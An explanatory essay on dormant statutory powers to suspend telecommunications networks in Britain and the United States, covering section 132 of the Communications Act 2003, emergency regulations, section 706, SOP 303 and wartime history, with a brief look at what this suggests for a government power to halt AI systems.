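# Unused powers to suspend telecommunications networks in democracies, and what they suggest about a power to halt AI

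## What a network suspension power is and what counts as unused

A suspension power is a statutory power to order a communications network or service to stop operating, wholly or in part. Several democracies have such powers, as do authoritarian governments. In the United Kingdom, a minister can act under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 on grounds of public safety, public health or national security. In the United States, the President can act under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 after formally proclaiming war, a threat of war or an emergency. Ministers and lawyers usually treat these powers as a last resort, for when every lesser measure has failed or would be too slow.

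Some governments suspend networks often. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, documented 133 internet shutdowns in 2024, up from 124 the year before, and India has had more of them than any other country since 2019. Britain and the United States have almost never used their suspension powers in peacetime. These powers appear to be dormant, meaning that they are in force but have never been used, or have not been used for decades. Whether they are dormant depends on what counts as a suspension and what counts as disuse, and writers on the subject are often imprecise about both.

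### What a suspension is not

A suspension order goes to a provider, a company that runs a network or offers a communications service (American and Australian statutes call it a carrier). The order stops the service for everyone who depends on it, whatever they have done. Blocking a website or app, cutting off one subscriber and punishing a provider for breaching its licence can look similar from outside, but they are different acts under different laws.

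Blocking cuts off a particular site or app but leaves the internet connection working. The order typically goes to the companies that supply internet access, which then refuse to carry traffic to that site or app. Researchers do not agree on whether to call this a shutdown. The Internet Society's policy brief on shutdowns treats content blocking as a separate matter, but its *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* includes the blocking of apps and content. Björksten (2022), in *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns*, written for the digital-rights group Access Now, classifies blocking by purpose, so that blocking WhatsApp is a shutdown because people use it to talk to each other, while blocking Wikipedia is censorship because people use it to read. The Oxford Internet Institute uses "internet shutdown" as an umbrella term for blackouts, network shutdowns, platform blockages and slowdowns. A government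 that blocked a messaging app for one afternoon would therefore appear in some counts and not in others. The narrow sense, which excludes blocking, is the right one here because the statutes at issue are aimed at networks and services themselves. In that sense, an order telling a messaging company to stop running its own service would be a suspension, and an order telling other companies not to carry it would be a block.

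Cutting off one subscriber is easier to distinguish from a suspension. A phone company that disconnects a customer for an unpaid bill, or a court that bars an offender from going online, acts against a person or a line and doesn't affect the neighbours. A suspension affects everyone in an area, even if that area is a single tunnel.

Suspension as a punishment is the hardest kind to distinguish from emergency suspension, because the effect on the provider can be identical. Under section 42 of the *Communications Act 2003*, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, may suspend a provider's entitlement to operate if the provider seriously or repeatedly fails to pay its administrative charges. The wording closely matches that of the emergency power in section 132, but Ofcom must first warn the provider and hear and consider its objections, and the suspension must be proportionate to the breach.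 If the provider is a repeat offender, fines must already have failed. The official notes to the Act describe a similar power in section 140 for companies that seriously and repeatedly withhold information. Section 132 requires no wrongdoing, and the provider gets its hearing afterwards. A search for "suspension" in Ofcom's records could therefore find a company that did not pay its fees, which would not be evidence that a minister had ever used the emergency power.

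### How an order reaches the equipment

In Britain, an order to suspend a network passes from a minister to the regulator, Ofcom, and then to the provider. The minister gives Ofcom a direction, which is a legally binding order from a minister or regulator to a named body. Ofcom must then give the provider a direction of its own, naming the networks or services to stop. Under the provisions headed *Powers to deal with emergencies*, the provider's direction takes effect when Ofcom notifies it, unless the direction sets another time, and a provider that carries on commits an offence punishable by a fine. The law firm Pinsent Masons described the same route after the English riots of 2011, when politicians were arguing about whether to shut down social media.

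American officials have a more detailed procedure for mobile networks, known as Standard Operating Procedure 303, or SOP 303. It arose from a mistake made after the London transport bombings of July 2005, when US authorities cut mobile service in four tunnels leading into New York City as a precaution. *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, by NSTAC, the committee of industry executives that advises the President on telecommunications, records that they did so without telling the carriers or the public beforehand, and that this caused disorder when people most needed their phones. SOP 303 followed in March 2006. Under it, a state's homeland security adviser, that adviser's designee, or the operations centre of the federal Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides that service should stop in an area, which may be a bridge or a whole city. A federal office called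 the National Coordinating Center then checks that the decision is genuine, asks the requester a series of questions about whether the shutdown is necessary, and notifies the carriers in the area. When the need has passed, the Center runs a similar process to restore service.

DHS's *NCC Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) 303* is a procedure, not a statute, so it is not itself a suspension power. Its purpose clause is about coordinating "requests for the disruption of cellular service", and the word "requests" leaves it unclear whether a carrier could refuse. A provider that follows an informal request can turn off the same equipment as one that follows a binding direction.

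Either chain ends with the provider's own engineers. Governments rarely own the equipment, and the press-freedom group Media Defence notes that they typically need the cooperation of the private companies that do. Björksten lists eight technical methods of shutdown, some of which are available to saboteurs as well as to companies under orders. The crudest is to turn off the power to the masts. A provider can also withdraw its routes, the announcements networks exchange about which addresses they can reach, which leaves outside traffic with no path in. Or it can disable the Domain Name System, the directory that turns a site's name into a numerical address. BBC Science Focus' *Is it possible to turn off the internet worldwide* describes Egypt's 2011 shutdown as a combination of the last two methods, which the government ordered four national providers to carry out.

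The effects the public would notice depend on the method and scope of the suspension. If the masts are off, phones show no signal and even emergency calls fail. If the order covers only mobile data, calls and home broadband keep working. In Egypt the landlines stayed up, and Harding's 2011 *Independent* article, *Could the UK Government shut down the web*, describes activists getting back online through old dial-up modems. The article also reports experts' doubts that a British cut-off could ever be complete, because the country then had more than 3,000 internet providers and at least ten undersea cables, and some mobile operators could have routed their traffic through Germany or Spain. A British shutdown would therefore probably cut off some people and not others, possibly without an announcement, and those affected would have trouble telling it from a fault. Björksten similarly writes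 that when a shutdown is carried out at the level of power and cables, outside observers can detect that a network has gone down without knowing whether it was deliberate.

### Four kinds of disuse

"Never used" is a claim that covers several different situations.

The plainest kind of unused power is one under which nobody has ever given an order. The usual British candidate is section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, which has been fully in force since December 2003.

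A power may also have been used in wartime but not since, as with Section 706, which Franklin Roosevelt invoked during the Second World War. Wartime use shows that the mechanism worked once, under conditions that courts and the public judge differently, but it is weak evidence of what a president would do in a peacetime emergency.

Some powers go unused while officials use a related one. Until 2016 the British public knew very little about section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984, which let ministers give directions to telecommunications companies in the interests of national security. That year the Interception of Communications Commissioner's Office (IOCCO), the watchdog for official access to private communications, published the number of directions for the first time. According to the press account reproduced in Statewatch's *UK: Mass surveillance mandated in secret*, fifteen directions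 were in force for the bulk collection of data and another eight for purposes such as provision for the emergency services. As described, these were not shutdowns. But a reader who heard only that section 132 had never been used might wrongly conclude that British ministers did not give secret orders to phone companies.

Finally, a power may seem unused because its use was secret. This made Section 94 appear unused to outsiders for three decades, and the same may be true of SOP 303 now. In August 2011 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) in San Francisco cut mobile service in several stations for three hours during a protest. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* records that BART "supposedly" did so under SOP 303, and the public record does not establish that anyone followed the procedure that day. No one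 outside government can say how many other times officials have followed it.

These categories can overlap, and a power can move from one to another when a document is released. This is a reason to record who made each claim of non-use and when.

### Why proof of non-use is scarce

Because non-use leaves no record, proof of it has to come from someone who can see everywhere an order would appear and who reports finding none. Very few people are in that position, and the law often does not require them to report what they know. Sections 132 and 133, for example, do not require the minister or Ofcom to publish a direction or tell Parliament about it.

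Complete records may not exist either. IOCCO's *Report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner* for 2016 notes that the Security Service and GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, each keep a central record of section 94 directions, with the date, the minister and the network concerned. The inspectors were checking progress on IOCCO's own recommendations, which suggests that such records could not be assumed to exist earlier.

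Technical records help a little. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, explains that most American providers must report any mobile outage of 30 minutes or more to the Federal Communications Commission, so a three-hour cut ought to appear in those reports. But they would show only that service stopped, and the reason it stopped is what is in dispute.

Sources for the claim that a power was never used vary widely in reliability. The best is an official report to Parliament by someone with access to the records, and the section 94 review is the model. The government laid it before both Houses in July 2016, according to Parallel Parliament (2016), a site that republishes parliamentary business. Its author was independent of the ministers who gave the directions and could inspect the agencies. But the review covered only section 94, so it cannot show whether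 section 132 has been used.

The next source of evidence on whether a power has been used is ministers' answers to parliamentary questions. These carry some weight because a minister who misleads Parliament risks his job, but he answers only the question asked and relies on what his officials found. In October 2025 a member asked whether the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, another British emergency law, was adequate for cyber attacks. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied with the dates of the Act's five-yearly reviews (Parallel Parliament, *Cybercrime*, 2025). His reply was reasonable, but it is not evidence of whether the Act had been used. An answer counts as evidence of non-use only if the minister names the power and the period and states that no orders were made.

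Replies to freedom-of-information requests rank at about the same level as evidence, but a reply that no records were found reports only the result of a search, which may have been poor. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, asked DHS for the text of SOP 303 on 10 July 2012 (EPIC, *Cert Petition Appendix*). In August the department replied that it could find no such records, although the presidential advisory committee had already published a description of the procedure, including the date of its approval. DHS later went to court to withhold the document, and EPIC's *DC Circuit Backs Agency Secrecy on "Internet Kill Switch"* (2015) reports that the appeal judges largely sided with the department. The Supreme Court declined the case in January 2016, according to EPIC (2016), which had by then obtained a redacted version.

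Press statements are weaker evidence still. Harding quotes the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, then responsible for section 132, as saying that it would take "a very serious threat" such as a major cyber attack for ministers to use the powers. The department was describing a threshold and did not say whether any minister had used the powers, but later writers could easily take its statement for an assurance that none had.

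The weakest evidence of disuse is an assertion with no source. BBC Science Focus says that Britain has the legal authority to cut off the internet in a crisis and that "this power has never been used". The claim may well be true, but the article gives no source or period. It also doesn't identify the power, which matters because Harding names two Acts that could provide it. Many confident statements about disuse in both countries are similarly weak.

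### Four views of the disuse

If the powers really have gone unused, or nearly so, one view is that officials have considered shutdowns and rightly concluded that the harm would exceed the benefit. Another is that legal and institutional barriers prevent officials who want a shutdown from getting one, or from getting one in time. A third is that governments do not need the formal power because quieter means, especially informal requests, achieve the same result. The last is that an unused power is still dangerous because a less careful future government could use it.

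The first three are rival explanations, although more than one may be true of the same country. The fourth is a judgement about risk and is compatible with any of the others. The kind of disuse helps to decide between the explanations. If officials left a power unused but relied heavily on a related one, that favours the explanation that they had quieter means. Secret use of the power would completely undermine the explanation that they showed good judgement.

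The answer also matters for AI. Some governments have, or are considering, an AI halt power, which is a standing legal power for a public authority to order that an AI system, or the data centre running it, be stopped. Like section 132, it would let officials switch off privately owned infrastructure that many people depend on, in an emergency they may understand poorly. Would such a power also go unused, and if so, would that be because nobody needed it or because officials could not use it when they did?

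## The British power: section 132 of the Communications Act 2003

Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, headed *Powers to require suspension or restriction of a provider’s entitlement*, lets a minister have a network or service suspended, and section 133 deals with providers that carry on regardless. A company in Britain needs no general licence to run a network or sell internet access, although mobile operators do need licences for the radio spectrum they use. Instead, companies are entitled to operate on conditions that Ofcom sets. Section 132 lets the government take that entitlement away, for a whole company or for one of its services. It then becomes a crime for the company to keep operating, so the company turns off its own equipment without the minister ordering engineers to do it.

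### The grounds for acting

The power belongs to the "Secretary of State", which in British statutes means any senior minister who holds that title. The technology secretary is the obvious one to use it, but the home secretary could too. The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that acting is necessary, either for national security or to shield people from "any threat to public safety or public health".

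These grounds are wide. The threat need not be serious, imminent or national in scale. The official heading above the two sections refers to emergencies, but neither section contains the word. The department's 2011 threshold of a very serious threat was only policy, and a later minister could lower it without changing the law. On the national security ground, the minister does not have to identify a threat to the public.

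The requirement of reasonable grounds narrows the power. A minister who sincerely thought a shutdown necessary, but had no good reason to, would be acting unlawfully, and a judge could rule so. The strictness of this test seems deliberate, since the same section lets a minister lift a suspension whenever he "considers it appropriate". The word "necessary" also ought to rule out a shutdown where something milder would plainly do, although courts tend to defer to ministers on such judgements when national security is involved.

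### From the minister's direction to the end of the suspension

Suppose police find bombs in Leeds wired to phones on one operator's network, and the minister wants that network shut off in the city. The minister directs Ofcom to act against the operator. Ofcom has to comply, but it has some say over the wording of the order to the operator, because it gives whatever order it considers necessary to carry out the minister's direction.

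Ofcom's direction must specify the networks, services and facilities that it covers. The word "facilities" extends the power to companies that supply supporting infrastructure and never deal with the public. Section 132 does not provide for directions by area, so in this case Ofcom would presumably name the masts in Leeds. Ofcom could also restrict the operator's entitlement without suspending it, for example by allowing calls but not mobile data. A direction binds a provider only once Ofcom has notified that provider, so a national shutdown would require notifying every provider in the country.

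The suspension runs indefinitely unless Ofcom sets an end date, and nobody has to renew it. Ofcom can postpone the start, which might give a hospital time to move to another provider. It can also attach conditions to protect the provider's customers, including a requirement that the provider compensate them for loss or damage, or for "annoyance, inconvenience or anxiety". The operator in Leeds could therefore have to compensate its customers for a shutdown it neither wanted nor caused, and neither section entitles it to recover the money from the government.

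As soon as practicable after giving the direction, Ofcom must let the provider make representations about its effect and propose steps for remedying the situation. The operator in Leeds might offer to block incoming calls to certain handsets and leave everyone else connected. Ofcom may change the terms in response, but section 132 gives it no express power to end the suspension on its own initiative. That decision belongs to the minister, and if he directs Ofcom to revoke the suspension, Ofcom must do so, all at once or network by network. The section does not require the minister to hear the provider.

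The subsection that lets Ofcom change the terms appears to contain a drafting slip. It mentions representations made "under subsection (3)", but subsection (7) gives providers the chance to make them. The *Communications Act 2003*, as in force in May 2026, shows no amendment to section 132 since its enactment, so the slip has stood for more than twenty years. Regulations in 2011 updated cross-references in section 133 but did not correct this one. A provider's lawyers would probably have spotted it the first time anyone used the section, so its survival is a sign of disuse, though only a small one.

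### Penalties and claims

A lower court can fine a provider up to a statutory maximum for running a suspended service or breaking a restriction, and a higher court can impose a fine with no stated limit, but neither can impose a prison term. Neither section lets Ofcom's staff enter a building and switch off the equipment, so if a company were willing to pay the fine, the government would need some other power to stop it.

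If a provider breaks one of Ofcom's conditions, such as a condition to compensate customers, a customer who loses money as a result can sue, because the provider owes a duty to everyone whom a breach might affect. The provider has a defence if it took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence. A customer can also sue an outsider who harmed them by deliberately inducing the breach. Ofcom can use the same enforcement procedure that it uses against providers who break their ordinary regulatory conditions. But neither section gives customers a claim against the minister or Ofcom for the shutdown itself.

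Section 5 of the *Communications Act 2003* gives ministers a more general power to direct Ofcom, on grounds that include national security and public safety. Ministers cannot use it to suspend or restrict a provider, so they have to use section 132 for that. They must publish their section 5 directions but have no such duty under section 132, even though suspension is the more drastic step.

### Emergency regulations as a second route

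The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives the government another way to stop a network. Part 2 lets it make emergency regulations, temporary laws that take effect before Parliament has voted on them. These can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including banning specified activities, so they could presumably order a network to close. Statewatch's *The Civil Contingencies Bill*, a civil-liberties group's attack on the draft, warned that under it the government could have "all telecommunications cut off".

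The draft Civil Contingencies Bill was broader than the 2004 Act. It would have allowed emergency regulations when political, administrative or economic stability was under threat, and Statewatch objected that mere disruption to the work of government or the banks might count. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Disruption of communications is one of the harms that can make an emergency, and the Act allows regulations to protect or restore communications. A government that wanted to cut off a network under the Act would therefore have to rely on another purpose, most likely protecting life.

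The test is also harder to meet than the one in section 132. Whoever makes the regulations must be satisfied that they are urgently needed, and that existing law might not be effective enough or that relying on it would risk serious delay. A minister who only wanted to suspend a provider would struggle to show that existing law was inadequate, because section 132 already lets him suspend one in the time it takes to issue two directions. Emergency regulations would be more useful for things that section 132 cannot do, such as seizing equipment.

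Normally the monarch makes the regulations on ministers' advice, though a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. They lapse after 30 days at the latest, but the government can then make new ones. The government must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days after that unless both Houses approve them. Both Houses can also agree to cancel or amend them. A shutdown made this way would therefore need Parliament's approval within about a week to continue, whereas a section 132 suspension could last a year without any vote.

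As far as is publicly known, no government has made regulations under Part 2 of the 2004 Act. The Covid-19 pandemic was the obvious occasion to do so, but in 2020 ministers relied instead on public-health legislation and a new Coronavirus Act. Non-use is more certain here than with section 132, because regulations must go before Parliament and lapse if it does not approve them. By contrast, earlier governments repeatedly used the Act's main predecessor, the Emergency Powers Act 1920, during strikes, most recently in the 1970s.

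### What ministers have reported to Parliament

Section 390 of the *Communications Act 2003* requires the Secretary of State to lay reports before Parliament on how he has carried out his functions under that Act and several related ones. After the first report, each should cover twelve months. The section has no exemption for secret directions, so in principle any section 132 direction should appear in the next report. But the delay can be long. A minister who gave a direction in late December 2024 would not have had to report it until the fourteenth report, in July 2026. The duty also does not cover directions under laws not listed in section 390, including section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984.

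The reports from 2007 to 2009, which cover 2006 to 2008, are the least useful. They are BERR's *Third Report on the Secretary Of State's functions* (2007) and *Fourth Report on the Secretary of State’s functions* (2008), and the *Fifth Report on the Secretary of State’s functions* (2009) from BIS, which succeeded BERR as the business department. Each consists of a table of statutory instruments, the formal published regulations that ministers make, with entries on matters such as the television licence fee. A direction to Ofcom is not a statutory instrument, so ministers could have given one in any of those years without it appearing in these tables.

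The government published its *ninth report on the Secretary of State's functions* (2014), covering 2012, early in 2014 and did not publish another until July 2021. The *Tenth Report on the Secretary of State’s functions* (2021), from the culture department (DCMS), covered eight years and described the gap as "an oversight". The media minister, John Whittingdale (2021), apologised the same day in a written statement to the Commons. But he said the government had been "fully transparent", because whenever ministers used a power they had followed the relevant parliamentary procedure, announced it, or both.

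Whittingdale's statement does not establish that section 132 had gone unused, though taken literally it comes close to saying so. Section 132 has no parliamentary procedure, and no announcement of its use is known, so if every use of a power had involved one or the other, section 132 had not been used. But Whittingdale was apologising for missed paperwork and did not mention section 132. And where a power has no procedure attached, a minister can be said to have followed the relevant procedure whatever he does.

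The tenth report is better evidence. Alongside the statutory instruments, it has a table of other decisions, most of them appointments to the boards of broadcasters and of Ofcom. The table includes a September 2017 direction in which the home secretary told Ofcom, on national security and public safety grounds, not to legalise the unlicensed commercial use of certain devices that connect calls to mobile networks. That was a section 5 direction, and the courts later ruled it unlawful, as Devereux Chambers' *The Secretary of State’s power to issue directions to Ofcom* (2020) explains. A department that listed another minister's security direction would probably have listed a section 132 direction too, if it had known of one. But the officials were reconstructing eight years of decisions and were not especially careful, since several of their entries date from 2021, after the period had ended.

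Whittingdale promised annual reports from then on. The next one, DSIT's *Eleventh Report on the Secretary of State's functions* (2023), came from the new science and technology department and covered two years "in the interest of efficiency". It has no section 132 entry, although it lists the October 2022 direction to 35 telecoms companies about equipment from Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer. The table of decisions in DSIT's *Twelfth report on the Secretary of State's functions* (2024) repeats all seventeen entries from the previous report, the latest from November 2022. The report adds new statutory instruments but no directions for 2023, the year it was supposed to cover.

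DSIT's *Thirteenth report on the Secretary of State's functions* (2025) lists new entries for 2024, but none under section 132. Its *Fourteenth Report on the Secretary of State’s functions* (2026), which covers 20 December 2024 to 19 December 2025, has none either. Every entry in the fourteenth report's table of functions is a document, such as an annual report or a code of practice, whereas the previous year's table also included appointments, so the department's idea of what to report seems to vary from year to year. The department also describes the fourteenth report as covering legislation relevant to itself, the culture department and the health department, and does not mention the Home Office. If a home secretary had used section 132 on national security grounds, the report might not have listed it.

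None of these eight reports states that section 132 went unused, but it does not appear in their lists of what ministers had done. A complete check would also need the first and second reports, which run to the end of 2005, and the sixth to ninth, which cover 2009 to 2012. The most interesting of those is DCMS's *eighth report on the Secretary of State's functions*, because its period includes the riots of August 2011.

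A section 132 direction involves the minister, Ofcom and the provider. Ministers could hardly have suspended a major network without the public finding out that something had happened, because its customers would have noticed within minutes. A restriction on a small company that carries traffic for other companies might well have passed unnoticed.

Parliamentary answers and freedom-of-information replies could fill the remaining gaps, but none that addresses the use of section 132 is easy to find, though some may exist. An MP could ask whether any Secretary of State has given Ofcom a direction under section 132 since July 2003, when the section first came partly into force. Ofcom would be a better body to ask, because every direction has to pass through it, whichever minister gives it, and it has been the regulator throughout, while responsibility for the section 390 reports has moved between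 departments several times. Ministers or Ofcom could decline to answer on national security grounds. But if Ofcom replied that it had received no directions, and gave the dates covered, that would be stronger evidence of non-use than all the reports to Parliament so far.

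## The American power: section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 sets a stricter test for wires than for radio, whereas Britain's section 132 applies one test to every network. Section 706 gives the power to the President, who can act without going through a regulator. The US Code prints it as section 606 of Title 47, so many writers call it section 606. Franklin Roosevelt invoked three of its subsections within three months of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and Harry Truman invoked one of them again in 1951. JURIST's commentary *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), which describes the power as "rarely if ever" invoked, is therefore wrong to suggest that it may never have been invoked. But no President is publicly known to have used the section to cut off the public's telephone or internet service.

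### What the section allows

The nearest equivalent to section 132 is the President's power to close stations and facilities, which subsection (c) grants for radio and subsection (d) for wires. Subsection (a) lets him give essential messages priority, which could slow other traffic but is not a suspension. The table compares the three subsections as they stand in the US Code's *War powers of President* (2010).

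| Subsection | What it covers | When the President may act | What he may do | When the power ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Messages sent through any carrier | During a war in which the US is engaged | Give priority to messages he judges essential to defence | With the war |
| (c) | Radio stations, and devices that could help an enemy navigate | After proclaiming war, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency, or to preserve US neutrality | Suspend or amend the regulator's rules, close stations and remove their equipment, or let a government department use or control them | No fixed end |
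| (d) | Wire facilities and stations | After proclaiming a war, or threat of war, involving the US | The same, for wires | Six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if both houses of Congress so resolve |

To use either closing power, the President need only deem it necessary for national security or defence, whereas a British minister must have reasonable grounds. Congress's right to end the wire power early may be weaker than it looks, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let Congress override the executive without sending the President a bill.

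Under subsection (e), the owner of a station or line that the government uses or controls is entitled to fair payment. The President sets the amount and asks Congress for the money. An owner who thinks the amount is too low receives 75 per cent of it and can sue for whatever more is needed to make the payment fair. The section does not provide for payment when a network is closed, so on its wording the government would owe more for running a network than for shutting it down. A provider that obeys a priority order under subsection (a) is immune from penalties and liabilities for doing so, but subsections (c) and (d) give no such immunity to a provider that obeys a closure order.

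Subsection (h) makes it a crime to disobey wilfully, punishable by a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum rises to 20 years for anyone who means to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. An American executive who kept a network running after it was ordered closed could go to prison, while a British company would face only a fine.

The other subsections matter less here. During a war, subsection (b) makes it a crime to obstruct communications by force or threats and lets the President send troops to prevent it. Subsection (f) preserves most state tax and police laws. Subsection (g) bars the President from rewriting a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule in a way the FCC itself could not.

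### Why wires have a stricter test

The radio power predates the Communications Act. Matthew Conaty, a former FCC enforcement official who now researches emergency communications at the University of Pennsylvania, traces it to the Radio Act of 1912 in *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, an article for CERL, a law and ethics centre there. Under the 1912 Act, radio licences let the President close or seize a station "in time of war or public peril or disaster". Woodrow Wilson did both soon after the United States entered the First World War. His order of 30 April 1917, which the radio engineering site RF Cafe titles "Taking Over Necessary and Closing Unnecessary Radio Stations", put the stations that the navy needed under government control. All the others had to close and remove their equipment, according to the *Radio stations* entry in the Monthly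 Catalog, the government's index of its own publications.

Wilson had no equivalent law for wires. He imposed censorship on cables, telegraphs and telephones two days before the radio order, relying on the Constitution and the declaration of war. In July 1918 Congress passed a resolution that let him take over telegraph, telephone, cable and radio systems for the rest of the war. He took over the telegraph and telephone systems at the end of that month and the undersea cables on 2 November, nine days before the armistice. Wilson's proclamations put the Postmaster General in charge and directed the companies' managers to carry on as usual. *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, 1941) reprints them. The seizures were meant to keep the wires working under government control, and the authority for them lapsed after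 the war.

Congress made the emergency power over radio permanent, however. An order from Herbert Hoover's presidency, collected by the American Presidency Project, quotes the radio law then in force, and its wording is nearly identical to subsection (c) of the 1934 Act. The Act had nothing comparable for wires beyond the wartime priority power in (a), which Conaty links to an older law that let the President give priority to goods on the railways.

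In June 1941, with the country at peace but under a proclaimed national emergency, Assistant Solicitor General Charles Fahy advised on how far President Roosevelt could control information leaving the country. His opinion is in the Justice Department's *Presidential Control of Wireless and Cable Information Leaving the United States* (1941). He thought the President could take over the nation's radio stations immediately, or leave them with their owners and stop particular messages. He found no such statutory power over cables in the Communications Act "or elsewhere". He believed the President could still control cable messages through the army or navy, as commander in chief, but he recommended legislation to remove any doubt.

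That legislation came after Pearl Harbor. On 18 December 1941 the House committee reported in favour of a bill to give the President power over wires. It argued that he could not control radio effectively without also controlling wires, since messages often travelled over both and could switch between them. The committee did not doubt that the large telephone companies would cooperate, but several thousand independent companies were also operating, and it thought the government could not stop to negotiate contracts with them in an emergency. The bill became law on 26 January 1942 and added subsection (d).

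The committee described the new power as "in substance" the one the President already had over radio, "in time of war or threatened war". It did not explain why it left out public peril, disaster and other national emergencies. Most likely, nobody needed them that December. The case for the bill was entirely military, and the committee was anxious not to seem to favour government control of the telephone system. Congress therefore probably set a stricter test for wires because of when it wrote the bill, not because it had decided that closing a telephone network is more serious than closing a radio station.

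### Fibre, mobile networks and data centres

The distinction between radio and wire now divides networks in ways that Congress could not have foreseen. The 1934 Act defines wire communication as transmission by "wire, cable, or other like connection", which almost certainly includes optical fibre. Mobile masts and satellite links transmit by radio. If a President proclaimed a national emergency over a criminal cyber attack, for example, he could close a mobile operator's masts under subsection (c). He could not close the fibre lines into people's homes unless he also proclaimed a war or a threat of war. The committee of 1941 wanted the President to control both radio and wire or neither, but in a peacetime emergency he can control only radio.

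In practice the barrier may be low, because the section does not define a threat of war and the President proclaims it himself. He could also argue that a home Wi-Fi router is a radio station, though he could hardly enforce an order to close millions of them.

The radio power in subsection (c) covers a device that is not a radio station only if it is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". *In a State of Emergency, the President Can Control Your Phone*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, claims that the power covers laptops, hair dryers and light switches because they all give off some radio energy, but a light switch does not meet that condition.

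*Trump's Struggles With the Networks Over his 'Election Integrity' Speech*, from the presidential-power newsletter Executive Functions, suggests that a broadcaster could use the same phrase about navigational aids to argue for a narrower power, one that covers only the danger that worried Congress, enemy aircraft and missiles homing in on American signals. The argument is weak textually. The 1934 version already let the President close any radio station, and the phrase seems to have been added by a 1951 amendment that extended the power to other devices. Truman's order under the amended section, signed less than two months later, covers any radio station "and also" any device that could serve as a navigational aid.

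It is also unclear whether the President can order anything milder than a shutdown. A Senate committee considered this in 2010, and *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, by the law professor David Opderbeck, quotes its report. The committee understood section 706 to let the President "shut a network down", but it doubted that he could order a company to block one piece of malicious traffic. Fahy had read the power over radio more flexibly, since he thought that control of a station included control of individual messages. The Senate committee also had a reason to find a gap, since it was promoting a cybersecurity bill that would fill it.

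The same committee doubted that the President could use the section to give orders to a company outside the communications sector, such as an electricity generator. His power over data centres is less clear. The Act counts facilities "incidental to" a transmission as part of wire communication, so a President who had proclaimed a war or threat of war could plausibly close the cables and switches that connect a data centre to the outside world. He would have more trouble justifying an order to stop the computers themselves. Servers that relay messages might count as incidental to communication, but chips training an AI model would not obviously count, even though the model's developers send data in and out over fibre.

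The priority power in subsection (a) also applies only to a "carrier". Conaty worries that the FCC's repeated attempts to classify internet access companies as carriers could extend the power to them. In January 2025, however, a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's latest attempt, so for now the power fits telephone calls better than internet traffic.

### What the government ordered in the Second World War

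Roosevelt first used the section to control communications on 10 December 1941, three days after Pearl Harbor. Executive Order 8964 (listed in Monthly Catalog's *Radio stations*, 1941) set rules for using, controlling and closing radio stations and for giving some communications priority, so it drew on both subsections (a) and (c). Roosevelt exercised the radio powers through the Defense Communications Board, which brought together the heads of army and navy communications, officials from the State and Treasury Departments and the FCC chairman.

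The largest closure of the war affected amateurs, who talk to one another by radio as a hobby. The contents page of the trade weekly Broadcasting (1941) for 15 December lists a report headed "50,000 Amateur Stations Shut Down". A bulletin of 29 December, from a collection called *Messages copied from W1AW about WWII*, told amateurs that they could return to the air only for defence work and only with an FCC order. A governor, mayor, police chief or similar official first had to certify to the board that the work was essential. According to RF Cafe, ordinary amateur operation did not resume until 15 November 1945, and then only on two bands.

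This closure lasted almost four years, but it may not have been a use of subsection (c). The FCC, which licensed the amateurs and ordered them to stop, may have relied on its ordinary powers over licensees.

Roosevelt (1942) invoked the wire power six weeks after Congress created it, giving it to the same board in *Executive Order 9089*. The order declared it necessary for the government to take over some wire facilities and to "inspect, supervise, control, or close" others. The board could act only where essential to the war, and had to avoid disrupting industry or harming civilian morale as far as possible. Owners would keep running their businesses unless the board decided otherwise.

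The board, which became the Board of War Communications in June 1942, did give orders. *Records of the Board of War Communications*, a National Archives guide to its papers, states that the board controlled the use of radio and wire, set priorities and "directed the closing of stations and facilities". The guide does not specify whether any of these were wire facilities, so it does not prove that anyone ever closed a telephone or telegraph line under (d). The board's minutes and files, which fill 51 feet of shelving, might settle the question.

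Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship, which examined cable and radio messages to and from foreign countries, under a different statute that Congress passed on 18 December 1941 (German American Internee Coalition, *Executive Order 8985*). Wartime censorship is therefore not evidence that section 706 was used.

Officials also turned down at least one proposed nationwide shutdown, though the decision came from the FCC rather than the President. On 10 March 1943 the FCC announced in a press release that it had rejected a proposal to suspend AM broadcasting, then the main form of radio, for the duration of the war.

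*Executive Order 9831* (Truman, 1947) abolished the board in February 1947 and revoked the wartime orders on radio and wire. That July Congress set an official end to the war for the purposes of section 706, which started the six months for which the wire power could remain in force after the war.

### How James Fly kept the government out of broadcasting

The attempt Reason describes took place on 11 December 1941, the day Germany and the United States declared war on each other. Roosevelt told his press secretary, Stephen Early, that the government should take over one of the national broadcasting networks. Early passed this on to James L. Fly, who chaired both the FCC and the Defense Communications Board. Roosevelt had given the board his powers over radio only the day before, so Fly would have had to carry out the takeover.

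According to Reason, Fly was a civil libertarian who strongly opposed the idea, and he had spent more than a year on his own plans for wartime propaganda. He won over his colleagues with the practical argument that popular entertainers such as Jack Benny and Bob Hope, speaking on their usual programmes, would persuade Americans far better than officials lecturing them on a state-run station. The government never took over a network.

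Roosevelt had invoked section 706 the day before, and the board later ordered closures. Reason therefore goes too far when it calls this the only serious attempt to use the section and writes that the power has "never been used". Its claims hold only for a government takeover of national broadcasting, which Fly prevented.

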